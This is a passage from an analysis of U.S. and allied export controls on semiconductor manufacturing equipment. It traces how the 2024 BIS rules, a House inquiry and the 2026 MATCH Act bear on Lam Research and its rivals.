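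CSIS also points to solar cells. China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them, even though the United States had no export controls on those machines. Chipmaking tools are much harder to build, so the comparison shows only that China can catch up in an industry without being provoked by export controls.

The controls probably increased demand for Chinese tools, especially at factories that feared losing American parts and service. It is much less certain that they advanced Chinese toolmakers' technology. If controls do help Chinese toolmakers, multilateral controls could help them more, because Chinese factories would lose their Japanese and Dutch suppliers as well. The multilateral controls that American toolmakers propose would therefore protect them much better from Japan's Tokyo Electron than from China's Naura.

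### Did lost revenue cut American research?

Lofgren and Padilla warned that another round of unilateral controls could send American toolmakers into a "death spiral" of falling revenue, research and market share. Patel and colleagues call this absurd. They point out that in the two years after October 2022 the American companies' revenue stayed near record levels, their gross margins grew and their research spending held up. Applied's chief executive told investors that the company had grown faster than the equipment market in 2023 even though trade rules shut it out of more than 10% of the Chinese market.

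Toolmakers have also told investors that lost Chinese orders tend to reappear elsewhere. In 2022 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said that if customers decided against investing in China "it doesn't matter that much", because they would build the capacity in another country. Applied's finance chief made a similar point in 2023. Companies have reason to reassure investors and to alarm regulators, so their statements to either group should not be taken at face value. The financial results are better evidence, and so far they contradict the idea of a death spiral.

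The good results of 2023 and 2024 do not rule out a smaller effect, because they came partly from Chinese stockpiling, which could not last. By the end of 2024, Applied's quarterly revenue from China had fallen 25% from a year earlier and Lam's had fallen 10%, according to Lim. An analyst told Lim that Chinese demand would be hard to replace.

Since then the AI boom has more than made up for it at Lam. Lam Research (2026) reported record revenue and a record operating margin for the June 2026 quarter, and its chief executive credited AI-driven demand. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose from $866 million to $916 million in one quarter on the company's adjusted figures. Lam might have spent more with unrestricted access to China, but with a 38% operating margin it was not short of money for research.

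The controls have had a more visible effect on where American companies build their machines. CSIS estimates that the three American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of American exports of such equipment to China in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that companies originally moved production abroad partly as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Lam's largest factory is now in Malaysia. When companies moved production for this reason, Chinese customers still got American companies' machines, but the United States lost the manufacturing work.

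## What the toolmakers sought in 2024 and 2026, and what followed

In 2024 the American toolmakers worried that Japan and the Netherlands would not match a new round of U.S. controls. In 2026 Congress took up a bill to make both countries match U.S. controls. The first version would also have cut further into the toolmakers' own sales, although matching controls seemed to be what they had been asking for.

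### The 2024 dispute and the December rules

In the autumn of 2024 the Biden administration was running late with new rules on chipmaking tools. The Reuters article *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales*, by Alper and Shepardson, reported that Washington had struggled to win the support of Japan and the Netherlands, and that American companies feared this would harm them unfairly. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had said publicly in March that Washington also wanted allied companies to stop servicing some machines already in Chinese factories.

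It is less clear what Lam itself asked for, because none of the statements described here is a request from Lam in its own name. None of the five largest toolmakers immediately answered Reuters' questions. Lofgren and Padilla's August letter asked for a pause in unilateral controls, and the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted every supplier country to adopt the same rules. Two members of Congress who favoured tighter controls wrote in November that they understood "some" toolmakers wanted to limit future unilateral controls.

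BIS published the new rules on 2 December 2024.

| Issue | What the industry and its supporters in Congress wanted | What the December rules did |
|---|---|---|
| New controls | No new unilateral controls for now | Controlled 24 more types of equipment, three kinds of software and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory |
| Listed companies | The same restricted buyers for every supplier country | Added about 140 organisations to the American Entity List |
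| Allied countries | The same rules for foreign rivals | Extended the foreign direct product rule to more machines made abroad, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands |
| Servicing | The same limits for foreign rivals | Left Japanese and Dutch companies free of the American limits |

On paper, the industry lost on all four points. The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands spared Tokyo Electron and ASML, and let their governments decide how much of the American list to copy. It did not cover Malaysia, where Lam has its largest factory, so Lam could not avoid the new equipment controls by shipping from there.

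The Entity List additions were more mixed for Lam. They included companies belonging to its Chinese competitors Naura and Piotech, which use some American parts, but also several of the newer chip companies that Lam may have redirected blocked sales to.

Lam said the same day that it expected the effect on its business to be broadly what it had anticipated, and it left its financial guidance unchanged. This is weak evidence of how severe the rules were, because Lam might already have planned for a large loss, and its guidance covered only the current quarter, which had less than four weeks left. We also can't conclude from the statement that lobbying had softened the rules without comparing the published version with earlier drafts and knowing which changes Lam had requested.

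### The House committee's inquiry

In November, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the five toolmakers asking for details of their sales to China and of transactions involving sensitive technologies. They also rejected the industry's main warning, writing that stronger controls were compatible with a thriving toolmaking industry.

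Three months later, the House Select Committee on China issued a press release, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), accusing Lam of failing to provide information about its China sales and missing deadlines it had agreed to. The lawmakers called this "unacceptable" and demanded full compliance. The release gives only the committee's side and does not specify which documents were missing.

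The committee's October 2025 report uses figures from all five companies, so Lam did eventually supply sales data. The delay might have come from a disagreement over confidentiality or the scope of the request, or from reluctance to share awkward numbers.

Moolenaar drew on the inquiry when he co-sponsored a new bill, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. In support of it, he cited the committee's finding that China had exploited loopholes to buy chipmaking tools.

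### The Hua Hong letters

The second Trump administration was slower to add controls. ChinaTalk's commentary *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says Washington had made no substantive update to its chip and toolmaking controls since December 2024. Reuters reported in April 2026 that BIS had held back new restrictions during trade talks with China.

In an exception that spring, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering several toolmakers to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to Yahoo Finance's *U.S. halts chip equipment shipments to China's Hua Hong*, which relays a Reuters report. The letters concerned factories that U.S. officials believed might make China's most advanced chips, and also covered Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking unit. Reuters had reported in March that Huali's Shanghai factory was moving towards 7-nanometre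 production, which only SMIC had achieved among Chinese companies.

Unnamed sources believed that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients of the Commerce Department letters. If so, Lam had received the kind of control it objects to. Such a letter binds the company that receives it, and all three reported recipients are American. Tokyo Electron could compete for any etching business Lam had to give up, unless the Japanese government gave it a similar order.

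The cost to Lam is not public. Its revenue from China fell in the June quarter but more than recovered in the September quarter, so either the lost orders were fairly small or orders from other factories in China more than replaced them.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026 with support from both parties. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version. Ricketts argued that current policy "puts American companies last" because allied controls are weaker, which is close to the toolmakers' complaint. Yet *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the congressman's office, lists endorsements from researchers and advocacy groups but none from a toolmaker.

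The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories to restrict.
2. They ask the other supplier countries to adopt countrywide controls on those machines, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing the listed factories.
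3. After 150 days, they either certify that every supplier country has done so or tell Congress which ones have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. The United States then applies its own controls to machines from the countries that have not acted.

The bill would give the United States authority over a foreign machine if it contains any controlled American content, or even a single chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. In practice, this would cover Tokyo Electron's etching machines and ASML's lithography machines. If a country later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift the American ones for that country's exports.

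The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, so part of Lam's Chinese revenue would be safe.

ChinaTalk says the bill would prevent any future president from relaxing the controls alone, but the House text expires after five years. During those years, a company that wanted a looser rule could not get it just by persuading BIS.

### Micron's support and the April revisions

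*Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*, Freifeld's report for Reuters, described Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, as a driving force behind the bill. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Micron had talked to lawmakers throughout the drafting and that its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had held private meetings with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee.

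Micron told lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar energy, and that this would threaten national security. Micron also has a commercial interest in the bill, which targets its competitors CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND. All three companies need the kinds of machines that Lam sells, so a law that held back CXMT and YMTC would cost Lam some sales in China. Lam might recover some of those sales if Micron or the Korean memory makers expanded instead.

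One source told Freifeld that Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were also lobbying on the bill. The article does not say what changes each company wanted. Six days earlier, Freifeld had reported that the original text, which one expert called a "runaway train", had upset companies in the United States and abroad because it added new restrictions as well as aligning allies with U.S. controls.

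Baumgartner then offered a narrower text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the committee vote on 22 April.

| Provision | Original text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial |
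| Machines singled out for countrywide control | Immersion lithography, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition, and deposition and etch for connections through silicon | Immersion lithography and machines under certain existing controls |
| Chipmakers covered | All factories of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, as well as other advanced Chinese factories | Factories of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC already under American restrictions, as well as other advanced Chinese factories |

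Lam had a good deal at stake in the list of machines, which included its cryogenic etching machines and its machines for connecting stacked memory chips. The original text would have controlled both across China, whatever their performance, so even a factory making older chips would have needed a licence to buy them, which the government would normally have refused.

The removal of cryogenic etching may have mattered less than it appears. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from getting these machines. The substitute also automatically covers any machine that already needs a licence for all of China and faces a presumption of denial. If cryogenic etching machines meet both conditions, the bill still covers them without naming them, and Lam gained little from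 the change.

Another addition in the substitute is closer to what the toolmakers had asked for. It provides that nothing in the bill directs the government to adopt unilateral controls that allied rules do not match in practice. The original ordered the government to tighten American controls within 150 days whether or not the allies had acted. The substitute also forbids officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied rivals.

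The committee advanced the bill by 36 votes to 8. Freifeld reported in *China criticizes US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* that lawmakers had revised it repeatedly "in the wake of lobbying". Lam probably welcomed several of the changes, but Tokyo Electron and ASML probably did too, and they had more to lose than Lam from the original servicing rule.

### Why the bill divides the toolmakers

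The American companies differ most clearly from their foreign rivals on servicing, because American limits already keep Lam, Applied and KLA out of China's advanced factories. Tokyo Electron and ASML keep full-time staff at those factories, according to ChinaTalk. A licence requirement for foreign companies would therefore have little effect on Lam's income but could significantly reduce that of Tokyo Electron, its main Japanese competitor. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income, but this can't be right for ASML, which expects all of its sales in China to make up only about 20% of revenue this year.

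ChinaTalk doubts that stricter servicing rules would stop the factories from working, although it cites experts who think the machines could fail within a year. Tokyo Electron and ASML mostly hire Chinese engineers to service the machines, and those engineers could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. ChinaTalk considers Chinese companies at or near the level needed for advanced etching and deposition, but far behind in lithography. If it is right, stricter rules would push factories towards Chinese suppliers soonest in etching and deposition, where Lam earns most of its money.

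The bill is also meant to slow those suppliers. Both House texts treat Chinese toolmakers' own plants as restricted factories, which would make it harder for companies such as Naura and AMEC to buy foreign parts. Under the substitute, officials would also have to consider controls on certain power generators and on electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing. Etching machines use both. Lam would benefit if these measures held back its Chinese competitors, but American companies that sell parts to those competitors would lose business.

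Lam could lose sales even from a rule aimed mainly at ASML. A factory that cannot buy an immersion lithography machine may cancel or shrink an expansion, and so need fewer etching and deposition machines. This matters most at factories making older chips, where Lam can still sell many of its products. NAND factories might be less affected, because they depend less on lithography.

So Lam could reasonably support the parts of the bill that restrict Tokyo Electron at factories Lam has already lost as customers, while opposing new limits on the rest of the Chinese market. ASML has much less reason to support any of the bill. Tokyo Electron would lose its current advantage over Lam and gain nothing obvious.

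China has also given companies a reason to keep quiet. On 13 April it issued a decree that lets it put those who promote or carry out "improper" foreign measures on a "Malicious Entity List". One source, who did not name the companies involved, told Freifeld that Chinese officials called American chip industry representatives to the embassy in Washington that month and discussed the bill, among other topics. Lam gets a third of its revenue from China, so openly supporting the MATCH Act would be risky, and its public silence wouldn't tell us much about its private position.

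### The bill in December 2026

Supporters soon looked for a way to attach the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner proposed adding it to the House version with the 240-day deadline unchanged, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defence bill in July, mainly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

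The Senate proved the more important route. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article Senator Banks's office posted on his website, cited several unnamed sources who said that the Senate's version of the NDAA would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. China's embassy objected that the plan would disrupt global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

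The White House had taken no public position in May. By late August, it and the technology industry opposed the three bills, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). Chalfant doesn't say whether Lam was among the industry opponents. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to put the bills in the final defence act anyway.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Faisal also describes a 150-day deadline for allies and a rule letting ASML and others service restricted machines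 with American permission. If that is accurate, negotiators kept the House committee's softer servicing rule but restored the original, shorter deadline.

The bill was not yet law on 5 December, but Congress hoped to hold the final vote before its holiday recess, according to a Taiwanese news report that day, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill unacceptable overreach, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle export controls through consultation. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. If the president signed the bill at the end of December with the 150-day deadline intact, Japan and the Netherlands would have until about the end of May 2027 to act, unless Washington granted an extension.
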